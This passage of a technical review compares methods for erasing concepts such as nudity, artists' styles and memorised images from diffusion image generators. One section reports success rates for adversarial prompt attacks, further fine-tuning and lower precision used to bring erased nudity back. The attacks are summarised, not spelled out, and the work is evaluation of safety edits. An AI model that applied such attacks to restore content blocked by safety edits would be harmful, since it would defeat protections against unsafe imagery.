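The paper is inconsistent about how its two losses differ. It describes CIP as "hard" unlearning and CSR as "soft", but its appendix calls CSR the stricter method. CSR's pictures also matched the prompts less closely in a comparison on nudity, where prompts for the removed concept had an average TIFA score of 0.31 after CSR and 0.46 after CIP.

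Both losses can also remove a painter's style, and with CIP, as few as ten steps were enough to remove Van Gogh's. Mansi and colleagues removed ten harmful concepts from one model, including violence, blood and knives. In checks with a vision-language model, the removal succeeded in 90.6% of cases and the retained concepts still appeared in 97.2%.

### Removing a combination but keeping its parts

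Removing a combination of concepts can mean stopping the model from drawing a child drinking alcohol while leaving it able to draw children and alcohol separately. TRuST needs no special loss for this because CLIP can score the whole phrase, and TRuST derives the mask from that score.

Mansi and colleagues used CSR to remove up to four combinations from the same model: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving a car, a child drinking alcohol, and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol. Prompts for the removed combinations had CLIP scores between 19.3 and 21.2, while other prompts stayed between 30.0 and 30.8. The FID change grew from 0.03 with one combination to 0.75 with four.

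The size of the effect is uncertain because the table lists the unedited model at 31.32 for both the removed combinations and other prompts, which looks like a general average rather than a score for these four phrases. The row for one combination also has the same CLIP, TIFA and FID figures as the nudity test, so those figures may not come from a separate measurement.

A low CLIP score also doesn't show which part of the picture is missing. The scores for the separate parts are more informative, and they stayed higher with TRuST than with CoGFD, which was designed for combinations and uses a language model to map related concepts. TRuST also needed about half as many steps.

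In the hardest cases, the concept to remove and the concept to keep differ only in how the same objects are arranged. After unlearning "cat on the table", the model could still draw a cat under the table, especially when trained with CIP. With CSR, one of the two objects sometimes disappeared, which fits poorly with the fact that the paper generally recommends CSR for combinations.

The masks suggest that a combination involves more than the weights for its parts. "Cat" and "Cat on a Table" shared seven concept neurons, while another 17 appeared only for "Cat" and 20 only for "Cat on a Table". These differences may be real, or the masks may vary between calculations. Computing the mask for "Cat" twice with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

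### Loss, preservation data or mask?

Some of TRuST's advantage over SalUn may come simply from its smaller edit. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 100 steps at TRuST's learning rate would move it by about 0.01 at most. SalUn runs for 13 times as many steps and can change half of the weights.

The preservation data matter, since removing dogs without that data also damaged the model's ability to generate cats. They may be especially important for combinations. COCO labels 80 kinds of object, including people, cats, cars and wine glasses, so the preservation pictures probably contain parts of several combinations that TRuST removed. SalUn also trains on retained pictures, but Mansi and colleagues don't say which ones they gave it.

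Recomputing the mask explains at most part of the difference, since SalUn++ also recomputes its mask but still damaged related concepts more than TRuST did.

A fair experiment would keep CSR, the preservation pictures and the number of steps the same and change only the mask. It would need at least these four versions:

- TRuST's recomputed mask;
- a fixed mask that contains every weight the recomputed mask ever selected;
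- a new random mask of the same size at each step;
- no mask within cross-attention.

If the random masks did as well as TRuST's, the loss, the data and the small size of the edit would explain the results. If the recomputed mask did better than the fixed one, it would matter when each weight is allowed to change. A fifth run, with SalUn's loss and TRuST's mask, would show how much the new loss contributes.

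### Selected neurons in language models

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) compares unlearning with and without a mask in language models. It combines neuron selection with an optimiser that uses curvature estimates. A neuron here is a unit with an activation in the feed-forward part of the network.

To score a neuron, they raise its activation from zero to its normal value $b$ in $m$ equal steps and compute the gradient of the loss at each step:

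$$\text{score}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=jb/m}\approx L(b)-L(0)$$

They then add up the scores over all the examples to be forgotten. A single gradient can give a poor estimate of the full effect of switching the neuron on when the loss curves between $0$ and $b$, but the sum follows the curve and approximates that effect.

The formula seems to have the wrong sign. $L$ is the negative log-probability of the answer, so a neuron that helps produce the answer lowers $L$ and gets a negative score. As written, the formula gives high positive scores to neurons that make the answer less likely, and SIMU selects those neurons. A missing minus sign in the paper would explain this. If the error is in the method itself, it would do less harm here than in zeroing, because training determines which way the weights move.

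SIMU then raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to retain. Its optimiser, Sophia, updates each weight by

$$-\eta\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar g}{\max(\gamma\bar h,\varepsilon)},\,1\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is a running average of the gradient, $\bar h$ is a running average of its square that serves as an estimate of curvature, and $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ keep the division stable. Weights take larger steps where the loss is flat and smaller ones where it curves steeply, and clipping limits every step to $\eta$. This resembles the inverse Hessian in influence functions, but it treats each weight separately. The mask applies only to the second feed-forward matrix in each layer. All the attention projections remain trainable, and everything else stays frozen.

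Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with a version that used the same optimiser and loss but did not select neurons. TOFU tests removing facts about invented authors, and LUME tests removing creative texts, invented personal details and real documents. The table shows exact-match accuracy for TOFU and a similar knowledge score for LUME.

| Benchmark | Model | To forget, no selection | To forget, SIMU | To retain, no selection | To retain, SIMU |
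|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | LLaMA2-7B | 10.3% | 20.0% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| TOFU | OLMo-1B | 22.8% | 10.3% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| LUME | LLaMA2-7B | 0% | 0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LUME | OLMo-1B | 0% | 0% | 85.0% | 85.4% |

Only LLaMA2-7B on LUME shows a clear gain, retaining nine points more knowledge with equally complete forgetting. On TOFU, LLaMA2-7B retained more but forgot less, while OLMo-1B retained less but forgot more. SIMU also freezes layers that the other version may change, so even this gain might come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right neurons. A version with randomly chosen neurons would test this.

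### A selection method borrowed from brain imaging

Li and colleagues did run a random control in an image generator. Their method, CeFlune, selects whole linear modules. It imitates a type of brain scan that compares activity during a task with activity at rest, using the concept's prompt as the task and an empty prompt as rest.

For the values $h$ going into or coming out of a module, CeFlune calculates a statistic that, when few values are zero, is nearly equal to

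$$\psi(h)\approx\frac{\sum_n|h_n|}{\sqrt{\sum_n h_n^2}}$$

The module's response is $\psi$ of its output minus $\psi$ of its input. The function $\psi$ measures how evenly activity is spread rather than how strong it is, so doubling every value doesn't change $\psi$.

CeFlune records this response at every denoising step and averages it over 60 random seeds, which gives each module one curve with the prompt and one without. It selects a module if the two curves show no statistically significant rank correlation. If the prompt doubled a module's response at every step, the curves would correlate perfectly and CeFlune would not select the module. It might select a module whose curves are both flat and noisy.

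An empty prompt is also a weak comparison, because a module may react differently to any prompt. When Li and colleagues compared the selections for 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories had a Jaccard index as high as 0.71. The selection is unstable with few seeds. For parachutes, the modules chosen with a single seed had an average Jaccard index of only 0.20 with the final set. With 50 seeds the index was 0.83, but those 50 were among the 60 used for the final set.

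CeFlune then trains the selected modules for 600 steps with four loss terms. The first moves the prediction for the concept's prompt towards ESD's goal. The second preserves the part of the prediction at right angles to the concept's direction, and the third penalises any remaining shift along that direction. The fourth trains the selected modules to respond to the concept's prompt as they originally did to an empty prompt.

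With CeFlune on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector failed to find the target in 96.8% of pictures on average over six concepts, compared with 86.7% for SalUn. CeFlune's CLIP score on ordinary prompts was lower, at 24.57 against 25.50. Removing parachutes took 36 minutes and 9 GB of memory with CeFlune, compared with five hours and 44 GB with SalUn. But removing parachutes also gave CeFlune its lowest CLIP score on ordinary prompts, 19.58. CeFlune's average removal rate was again 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 3 but only 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL.

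The most useful results come from versions of CeFlune with one part changed:

| Version | Target absent | CLIP score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Full method | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Random modules, same number | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Random modules, similar number of weights | 74.5% | 25.16 |
| Selected modules set to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |
| No penalty on shifts along the concept's direction | 71.6% | 25.80 |

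Retraining the selected modules removed the concepts much more often than retraining random ones with the same loss. But the random modules may have been of less suitable types, because the control matched only their number or size. The selection didn't protect ordinary pictures, since the CLIP score was slightly higher with random modules. Dropping one loss term reduced removal by 25 points, and picking random modules reduced it by 22 to 30, so the choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of modules.

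## Measuring damage to other concepts

Researchers usually measure damage to an edited model with average scores on everyday prompts, such as the CLIP score on COCO captions. An average can miss serious damage, because the damage tends to be concentrated in concepts that resemble the target. Suppose an edit that removes dogs also ruins cats, and 4% of the test prompts mention a cat. If the CLIP score on those prompts falls from 31 to 21 and stays the same elsewhere, the average falls by only 0.4 points. The average fell by about that much (0.35 points) when TRuST removed nudity with the CIP loss. Accuracy on other classes can also miss this damage if the classes are as different as a church and a tench.

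### Three rings of prompts

A more informative test sorts the prompts into three rings around the target. For dogs, they might look like this:

| Ring | Example prompts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Close concepts | "a cat", "a wolf" | How often each animal still appears, reported separately |
| Other content in the same prompt | "a dog next to a red bicycle" | How often the bicycle still appears |
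| Unrelated prompts | "a mountain lake" | CLIP score, FID and the accuracy of individual concepts |

The unedited model also makes mistakes, so it should generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise for comparison. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of pictures where a close concept is recognisable takes about 200 pictures from each model. Some published cases rely on a handful of samples.

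Measuring damage also requires deciding which related concepts should disappear with the target. Removing "dog" should also remove "puppy" but leave "wolf" intact. The boundary is less clear for a style, because an edit that removes Van Gogh's style might reasonably weaken imitations of his brushwork but shouldn't affect all painting of his period.

### Close concepts

Mansi and colleagues found that removing "Dog" without the preservation loss also damaged images of cats, while "Mountains" and "Rocks" looked unaffected. The evidence is only four sample pictures, but it fits the idea that damage depends on similarity to the removed concept.

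The preservation loss is meant to prevent this, but its COCO pictures probably include cats, so TRuST may train on cats while it removes dogs. Wolves and foxes would be a harder test because COCO has no labels for them. For nudity, Mansi and colleagues show samples in which related prompts such as "Beautiful Woman" still work, but COCO also contains many people.

Nguyen and colleagues give Rembrandt and Caravaggio as an example of two painters where erasing one's style can affect the other's. The LPIPS scores for the five artists whose styles they erased with CAD allow a rough comparison. The last column gives the change in other artists' pictures divided by the change in the target artist's.

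| Artist erased | Change in the target's pictures | Change in other artists' pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravaggio | 0.243 | 0.138 | 57% |
| Picasso | 0.258 | 0.127 | 49% |
| Rembrandt | 0.320 | 0.152 | 48% |
| Van Gogh | 0.198 | 0.089 | 45% |
| Andy Warhol | 0.208 | 0.056 | 27% |

Erasing Rembrandt or Caravaggio changed other artists' pictures the most, and erasing Warhol, whose pop art looks least like the rest, changed them the least. Each figure in the third column is an average over the other artists, so it doesn't show how much the Rembrandt edit changed Caravaggio's pictures. A table with one row per erased artist and one column per tested artist would show this. LPIPS also counts any visible change, including a different composition in the same style, so a human or a style classifier would still have to judge whether Caravaggio's style survived.

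### Other content in the same prompt

After an edit, a model can still generate flowers normally but omit them when the prompt also names the target concept. Mansi and colleagues tested for this with 300 prompts that asked for various objects in Van Gogh's style. They scored how often the style appeared and how often the other requested content appeared.

| Model | Van Gogh's style | Other content |
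|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.883 | 0.933 |
| After 10 steps of TRuST (CIP) | 0.183 | 0.817 |

The edit removed most of the style but also lowered the score for other content by 11.6 percentage points. Mansi and colleagues traced the loss to natural subjects such as roses, flowers and trees, so the average understates the damage to them. If a quarter of the prompts had been for such subjects and had accounted for all of the loss, the score on those prompts would have dropped by 46 points.

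They suspect that the model associates these subjects with Van Gogh because he painted them so often. The edit might have damaged the model's ability to draw flowers in general, or only when his name is in the prompt. Running the same 300 prompts without his name would show which. If the flowers returned, the weights for drawing them would be intact, and the problem would lie in how the edited model handles the name.

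### Unrelated prompts and unseen concepts

Pictures for unrelated prompts can get worse too. When Mansi and colleagues switched off the 23 "Van Gogh" neurons, the pictures that got worse included those for "Realistic Man". That prompt doesn't refer to painting, so this damage can't come from how the model handles Van Gogh's name.

Retraining with a preservation loss did better, at least on average. The CLIP score fell even less for the 40 COCO concepts held out of training than for the 40 used for preservation.

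But the average fall across the 40 unseen concepts, 0.0023 on a scale with a maximum of 1, could also come from a fall of 0.092 in just one of them. That concept's score would drop from about 0.31 to 0.22, close to the scores of 0.19 to 0.21 for the combinations that TRuST removed on purpose. Scores for each concept would show whether this happened. Mansi and colleagues also don't name the target they used in this test, so it's unclear whether any of the unseen concepts were close to it. The test would be most useful if it deliberately left the target's nearest neighbours out of the preservation set.

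### Do concepts share weights?

Nguyen and colleagues give the usual explanation for damage to other concepts, which is that one weight serves several concepts. Mansi and colleagues call this "neuron multiplexing". Neither paper measures the sharing directly.

One could compare the masks for different concepts, as Habbati and colleagues did for image classifiers. Rembrandt's mask should overlap more with Caravaggio's than with Warhol's. But overlap is only a rough guide to damage. Suppose two weights in Rembrandt's mask have $w\cdot g$ scores of 0.18 and −0.15 for Caravaggio. A mask based on absolute scores might include both, although zeroing them together would lower Caravaggio's objective by only about 0.03. Another 1,000 weights in Rembrandt's mask, each scoring 0.001 for Caravaggio, might all miss the cut-off for Caravaggio's mask, yet zeroing them would lower his objective by about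 1.

It would be more direct to take the edit for one concept and estimate its effect on another. If the edit changes weight $i$ by $\Delta\theta_i$, the change in the objective $J_r$ of a retained concept $r$ is approximately

$$\Delta J_r\approx\sum_i\Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial J_r}{\partial\theta_i}$$

For zeroing, $\Delta\theta_i$ is $-\theta_i$ for the weights in the mask and 0 for the rest. Researchers could predict the damage to many retained concepts this way and compare the predictions with the damage they measure after editing. If the predictions were accurate, they could also use them before editing to leave out of the mask the weights whose zeroing would do the most damage.

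Nearly every weight in a key or value matrix takes part in every prompt, so sharing might not be a property of individual weights. "Dog" and "cat" may interfere simply because their text vectors point in similar directions. If concepts correspond to directions, looking for directions may make more sense than looking for weights.

### Sparse features instead of weights

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

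$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as horses or a cartoon style. Papers often call these features neurons. Unlike the "concept neurons" in CAD or TRuST, they have activations and aren't weights of the image generator.

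Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, each on the output of a single cross-attention block. At each of 50 denoising steps, the block produces a vector of 1,280 numbers for each of 16 × 16 image locations. To find the features for a concept, they compare average activations $\mu_i$ on data with the concept, $D_c$, and without it, $D_{\neg c}$:

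$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_c)}-\frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

While the model generates a picture, SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number wherever they are more active than average, then converts the result back into ordinary activations. The model's weights don't change.

Most features score close to zero, so only a few are specific to any one concept. But the score can fail to show that similar concepts share a feature, because it subtracts the average activation over all other concepts. Suppose a feature responds equally to dogs and cats and to nothing else, and the comparison data cover 19 objects equally, including cats but not dogs. The average is then only a nineteenth of the activation for cats, so the feature scores about 95% as high as one that responds only to dogs. Subtracting the highest activation for any other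 object, instead of the average, would reduce the shared feature's score to zero.

In the nudity test by Mansi and colleagues, SAeUron raised FID by only 0.33 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.89. But TIFA, which measures how well a picture's content matches the prompt, fell from 0.813 to 0.749. UCE and ESD changed FID more, but both still scored 0.805 on TIFA. SAeUron's pictures apparently still looked normal but left out more of the content described in the prompts.

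### Detecting a concept and removing it

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, argue that sparse features detect concepts well but are poor controls for removing them. When the researchers tried to remove horses, weak suppression left horses in the picture and strong suppression caused severe visual artefacts, probably because the edited activations are unlike any the generator normally produces. At a typical suppression strength, their values were spread much more widely than usual.

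This is partly because SAeUron multiplies a feature's activation by its average activation on the concept and by a negative factor. With an activation of 3, an average of 2 and a factor of −1, the result is −6. Active features normally have positive values, so neither the autoencoder nor the generator was trained to handle a vector with negative ones.

Cassano and colleagues instead use the features only to find the image locations that contain the horse. They replace the vector at each of these locations with one from a randomly chosen location where the detector found no horse. On UnlearnCanvas, this gave an average score of up to 95.33%, a 3.82% improvement over the best earlier object-removal method based on sparse features. The benchmark measures removal of the target and accuracy on retained concepts, both in the target's domain (other objects, if the target is an object) and in the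 other domain (styles).

In-domain accuracy captures damage to closely related concepts better than FID does, but it still averages over all other objects, however similar they are to the target. The replacement method uses vectors the generator really produced, but it may combine them unnaturally, for example by putting a patch of sky in a field. If the detector marks every location, the method inserts random noise, which could be a problem for styles because they usually cover the whole picture.

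### What the "single neuron" is

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing one neuron is enough to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The neuron is a sparse feature, one of 3,072 that an autoencoder learned from the text encoder. Suppressing it subtracts a direction that can change all 768 numbers in a token's vector, so the result is not evidence that a single weight carries the concept.

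The method finds the feature by comparing 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". It keeps features that respond only to prompts with the concept and ranks them by how often and how strongly they respond. These pairs rule out features for women or photographs, but a feature for bare skin in general could pass, and suppressing it might also affect swimwear. Pairs that contrast nudity with swimwear would test whether the feature responds to both.

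| Features suppressed | Nudity detections | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 30.97 | 15.85 |
| 10 | 23 | 30.89 | 16.53 |
| 20 | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |

The FID here compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's. Using one feature worked nearly as well as using 20 and changed ordinary pictures slightly less. Its FID was lower than those of ESD (16.88) and UCE (22.87). These figures cover only unrelated prompts, although in sample pictures of several people the method removed nudity and left most of the scene unchanged.

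As He and colleagues write the formula, the amount they subtract comes from a list of words for the concept and doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so a request for a mountain lake would undergo the same subtraction as a request for nudity. The strength of the subtraction therefore matters for other concepts. When suppressing 10 or 20 features, they began to notice changes to other content at strengths above 1.0. They used a strength of 0.8 for the results in the table but 1.0 for their attack tests, so the retention figures and the attack results describe different settings.

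### Putting the correction into the weights

SAeUron runs its autoencoder every time the model generates a picture. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured a 73% increase in generation time on SDXL-Turbo. They use sparse features to prepare training data instead. Their method picks the cross-attention block whose features are most specific to the concept, suppresses those features, and records the block's resulting output. It then trains the block to produce these corrected outputs for prompts with the concept and its original outputs for other prompts. The autoencoder isn't needed after training.

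The table shows their results averaged over nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. "Absent" is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier did not find the target. FID compares the edited and original models on prompts without the target.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, one step: absent | FID | SDXL: absent | FID | Stable Diffusion 1.4: absent | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41 | 21 | 45 | 97 | 66 | 65 |
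| ConceptPrune | 39 | 27 | 78 | 197 | 51 | 81 |
| SAeUron | 44 | 28 | 42 | 47 | 97 | 267 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80 | 30 | 89 | 43 | 95 | 82 |

Concept Acupuncturist removed far more than the other methods on SDXL-Turbo, but it also changed unrelated pictures slightly more. It had both the best removal and the lowest FID only on SDXL. Sparse features therefore did not consistently protect other concepts better than editing weights directly. SAeUron's FID on SDXL averaged 47, but it was between 21 and 29 for three targets and 114 for parachutes.

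Xiahou and colleagues measured an FID of 267 for SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is hard to reconcile with the rise of 0.33 that Mansi and colleagues measured on version 1.5. The two measurements used different reference pictures, but UCE and ConceptPrune scored far lower than SAeUron in Xiahou and colleagues' test. Xiahou and colleagues may have suppressed the features too strongly, or the autoencoder may have been a poor fit for version 1.4.

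They also propose measuring damage inside the model. Their Feature Overlap score compares the 20 most active features before and after the edit. If $r_c$ is the share that stays the same for prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share for other prompts, the score is

$$\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90, compared with 0.58 for ConceptPrune and 0.57 for UCE. An unedited model scores 0.5 because both shares are 1, and a model whose features have all changed also scores 0.5 because both shares are 0. Xiahou and colleagues interpret UCE's score as little unlearning with little effect on other concepts, but confirming this would require reporting the two shares separately. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also favours a method that trains on corrections to the same features it measures.

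Some concepts don't have a feature of their own. Suppressing one feature removed nudity from SDXL-Turbo, but none of the five most active features for "Church" was enough alone to remove churches. Churches and parachutes both involve more features than nudity does, spread more widely, and parachutes were harder to remove. Removing parachutes from a model that had already lost churches brought some churches back, and the share of pictures without a church fell from 80% to 64%.

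Unlearning a concept can also remove other content described in the same prompt. On some nudity prompts, Concept Acupuncturist removed the whole person, though people still appeared normally for other prompts. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to strong suppression and partly to the lack of a replacement such as "clothed". A nudity classifier scores a picture with nobody in it as a success, and FID on unrelated prompts doesn't include the picture.

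## Checking whether the concept can be brought back

An edited model that stops drawing parachutes on request may still be able to draw them. Ordinary prompts test only some of the ways a model can turn text into a picture, and an edit can block those without changing the weights that produce the canopy and cords. Researchers therefore try to bring the concept back with adversarial prompts, further training, or a change in numerical precision.

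If the concept returns, the mask may have missed some of the weights that carry it, or the edit may only have suppressed it. Suppose a model draws a parachute whenever $a+b-s\ge3$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two groups of weights that help to draw parachutes and $s$ comes from weights that suppress them. At first $a=3$, $b=2$ and $s=0$. If the mask finds only the first group, zeroing that group lowers the total to 2 and the parachute disappears, but an unusual prompt that raises $b$ to 3 brings it back. An edit that raises $s$ to 5 also removes the parachute but leaves $a$ and $b$ intact, so anything that later disrupts $s$ can bring the parachute back.

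Zeroing the selected weights leaves the others unchanged, so it can't train them to suppress the concept. If the concept returns after zeroing, the remaining weights must be enough to draw it. After retraining, the concept can return either because the remaining weights are enough to draw it or because retraining only suppressed it.

A successful attack doesn't prove that the concept was still stored in the model. A long enough search might find an input that produces almost any picture, and a model never trained on images of nudity might still generate it by combining learned features of bodies and skin. The proper control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the concept. A failed attack is also only weak evidence that the concept is gone, because a different attack may succeed.

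### Attacks on models with zeroed weights

Nguyen and colleagues tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to remove nudity, using four attacks. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell use fixed prompts prepared without access to the edited model. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have access to the edited model's weights and adapt their prompts to it. The table gives the number of nudity detections for the first two attacks and the attack success rate for the other two.

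| Model | MMA-Diffusion, detections | Ring-A-Bell, detections | P4D, success | UnlearnDiffAtk, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,941 | 414 | – | – |
| CAD-Erase | 62 | 5 | 69% | 68% |
| ConceptPrune | 98 | 83 | 76% | 78% |
| RECE | 481 | 4 | 63% | 68% |
| ESD | 279 | 95 | 69% | 76% |
| UCE | 971 | 64 | 83% | 84% |

CAD-Erase cut detections by about 97% on the MMA-Diffusion prompts and 99% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but attacks with access to the model succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Detection counts and attack success rates aren't directly comparable, since one picture can contain several detections, but that can't account for such a large gap.

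The two attacks also brought back objects erased by CAD-Erase. They restored churches in 40% and 48% of attempts, parachutes in 46% and 56%, and the tench in 18% and 22%. With ordinary prompts, a classifier had recognised these objects in at most 2% of the edited model's pictures. ConceptPrune did worse, with both attacks restoring parachutes in 92% of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues read their results as further support for the localisation hypothesis, and the results on the fixed prompts support part of it. They found the weights using only the prompt "naked", but zeroing those weights also blocked prompts with very different wording. UCE, which changes what particular words produce, still left half of the detections on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The weights that CAD selects therefore seem to be part of a pathway that many prompts share.

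But the hypothesis also predicts that a model without these weights will not generate the concept, and the attacks contradict that. RECE, which does not score weights, resisted the attacks about as well as CAD-Erase, and clearly better for parachutes. So resistance to attack is not evidence that a method has found where the concept is stored.

A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true if the mask was too small. CAD-Erase zeroed 0.075% of the weights to remove nudity. Repeating the attacks with larger masks would test this. If a somewhat larger set of weights carries nudity and little else, the attacks' success rate should approach zero before the model gets worse at generating other concepts.

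Small differences between the methods mean little. For the tench, UCE and RECE were probably the same model, as in the tests with ordinary prompts, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 20% of the time against UCE and 10% against RECE.

### Attacks on retrained models

TRuST's attack success rates are far lower. Mansi and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured these rates:

| Model | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
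|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.9% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 79.7% |
| TRuST (CIP) | 0.11% | 0.83% | 6.2% | 0.27% | 1.18% |
| TRuST (CSR) | 0.13% | 0.93% | 7.7% | 0.46% | 1.75% |
| MACE | 2.3% | 7.6% | 37.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 32.0% |
| UCE | 10.3% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.0% |

In the SalUn row, P4D almost always failed, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded a third of the time. Testing with P4D alone would therefore have suggested that SalUn removed nudity almost completely. The paper overstates TRuST's lead on P4D as 14.33 percentage points over the strongest competitor. That is its lead over MACE, but it leads SalUn by only about one point.

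In TRuST's tests, the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded 6.2% of the time, although they were written without any knowledge of the edited model. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk had full access to the model and succeeded less often. An attacker with full access could reuse the MMA-Diffusion prompts, so P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk evidently failed to find some prompts that work. Their rates of 0.27% and 1.18% are therefore better read as the results of two particular attacks than as estimates of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

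The two papers' results are only roughly comparable. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE 84% of the time in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 43% in those by Mansi and colleagues. The gap between CAD-Erase's 68% and TRuST's 1.18% is larger, but each method's developers ran its tests. The results for ConceptPrune and SalUn come from other researchers, who were presenting a competing method. The high attack rates against ConceptPrune fit the partial recovery that *Roots Beneath the Cut* reported.

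Even if TRuST's resistance holds up, it won't show that a small, fixed set of weights carries the concept of nudity, because TRuST selects new weights at every step.

### Further training and lower precision

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Mansi and colleagues trained their edited model for 30 steps on 349 real pictures of nudity. The share of I2P prompts that produced a picture flagged as unsafe rose from 0.27% to 0.38%, a recovery they call negligible.

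The test includes no other edited model, so it can't distinguish a robust edit from a weak attack. TRuST's result would be impressive if 30 steps of training would have restored nudity to a model edited with ESD or SalUn, but uninformative if 30 steps were too few to restore it to any edited model. The edit itself took 60 to 100 steps, so an attacker could easily train for longer than 30. Longer training can teach nudity even to a model that never knew it, so a longer test would need such a model as a control, to check whether the edited model learns nudity faster.

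Rounding the weights to lower numerical precision can undo a small edit. Suppose retraining moves a weight from 0.07 to 0.06. The 16-bit format bf16 stores numbers of this size to within 0.0003, so the edit survives. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced between −0.2 and 0.2, both 0.07 and 0.06 round to 0.067, and the edit is lost.

Mansi and colleagues compared 32-bit precision with two 16-bit formats. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against the CIP version was 4.9% at 32 bits and 3.9% and 4.4% at 16 bits. Against the CSR version, it was 5.3% at 32 bits and 4.9% and 5.2% at 16 bits. But TRuST can probably move a weight by up to about 0.01, as in the example, so 16-bit rounding was unlikely to undo the edit. The test did not include lower precisions, at which rounding might undo it.

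The 32-bit result also differs from the main test, where the same attack succeeded only 1.18% of the time against CIP. For I2P, the rate was 0.83% in the 32-bit test and 0.11% in the main test. These rates are all low, but they vary four- to eightfold between two tests of the same method, so they aren't precise enough to rank methods that differ by one or two percentage points.

### The dispute over memorised images

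Researchers have used memorised pictures to test more directly whether removing a few neurons removes information from a model. Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training pictures almost exactly when given their captions. In 2024, two groups reported that they could stop this copying by switching off small sets of neurons or weights.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the value matrices of the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for neurons that make the model copy training images. Switching off one of these neurons has the same effect as zeroing the 768 weights that feed it. For each memorised caption, they first switched off every neuron whose activation was more than five standard deviations from its usual value. If the model still copied the training image, they lowered this limit in small steps and added the most active neurons in each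 layer until the copying stopped. They then switched the neurons back on one by one and kept off only those whose return restarted the copying.

For captions that produced exact copies, the final set had a median of four neurons, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons lowered similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. FID on ordinary prompts barely changed even with 750 neurons switched off. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for the copying and that few other pictures depend on them.

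A count of four neurons means that switching off those four was enough to block the copying of a picture. It doesn't show that they store the picture or that no other neurons took part in copying it. Suppose copying requires two neurons, A and B, and both are off. Switching A back on doesn't restart the copying while B is off, so the procedure drops A from the set. With A on, switching B on does restart it, so only B remains in the set, although A was just as necessary. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons they found as triggers and say that other parts of the network carry out the copying.

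The other method comes from *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024). It uses nearly the same procedure as ConceptPrune, which has the same lead author, but compares memorised captions with an empty prompt. It selected fewer than 1% of the weights, but it could hardly have selected more because it considers only the top 1% of each row. Different groups of ten memorised captions led to largely the same weights, so Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorised pictures share a small region of the model.

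As with CeFlune, a comparison with an empty prompt may select weights that respond to any text. The score also favours large weights whatever the prompt, so some overlap would occur without any memorisation. Comparing the weights selected for memorised captions with those selected for ordinary ones would show how much of the overlap is related to memorisation.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, then tested whether the pictures were gone. They measured how many memorised pictures a model could still reproduce, first from the original caption and then from other text inputs they searched for. All five researchers behind *Finding NeMo* took part, so they were partly re-examining their own work.

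| Model and edit | Copied from the original caption | Copied from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, shared-region pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, shared-region pruning | 0% | 53% |

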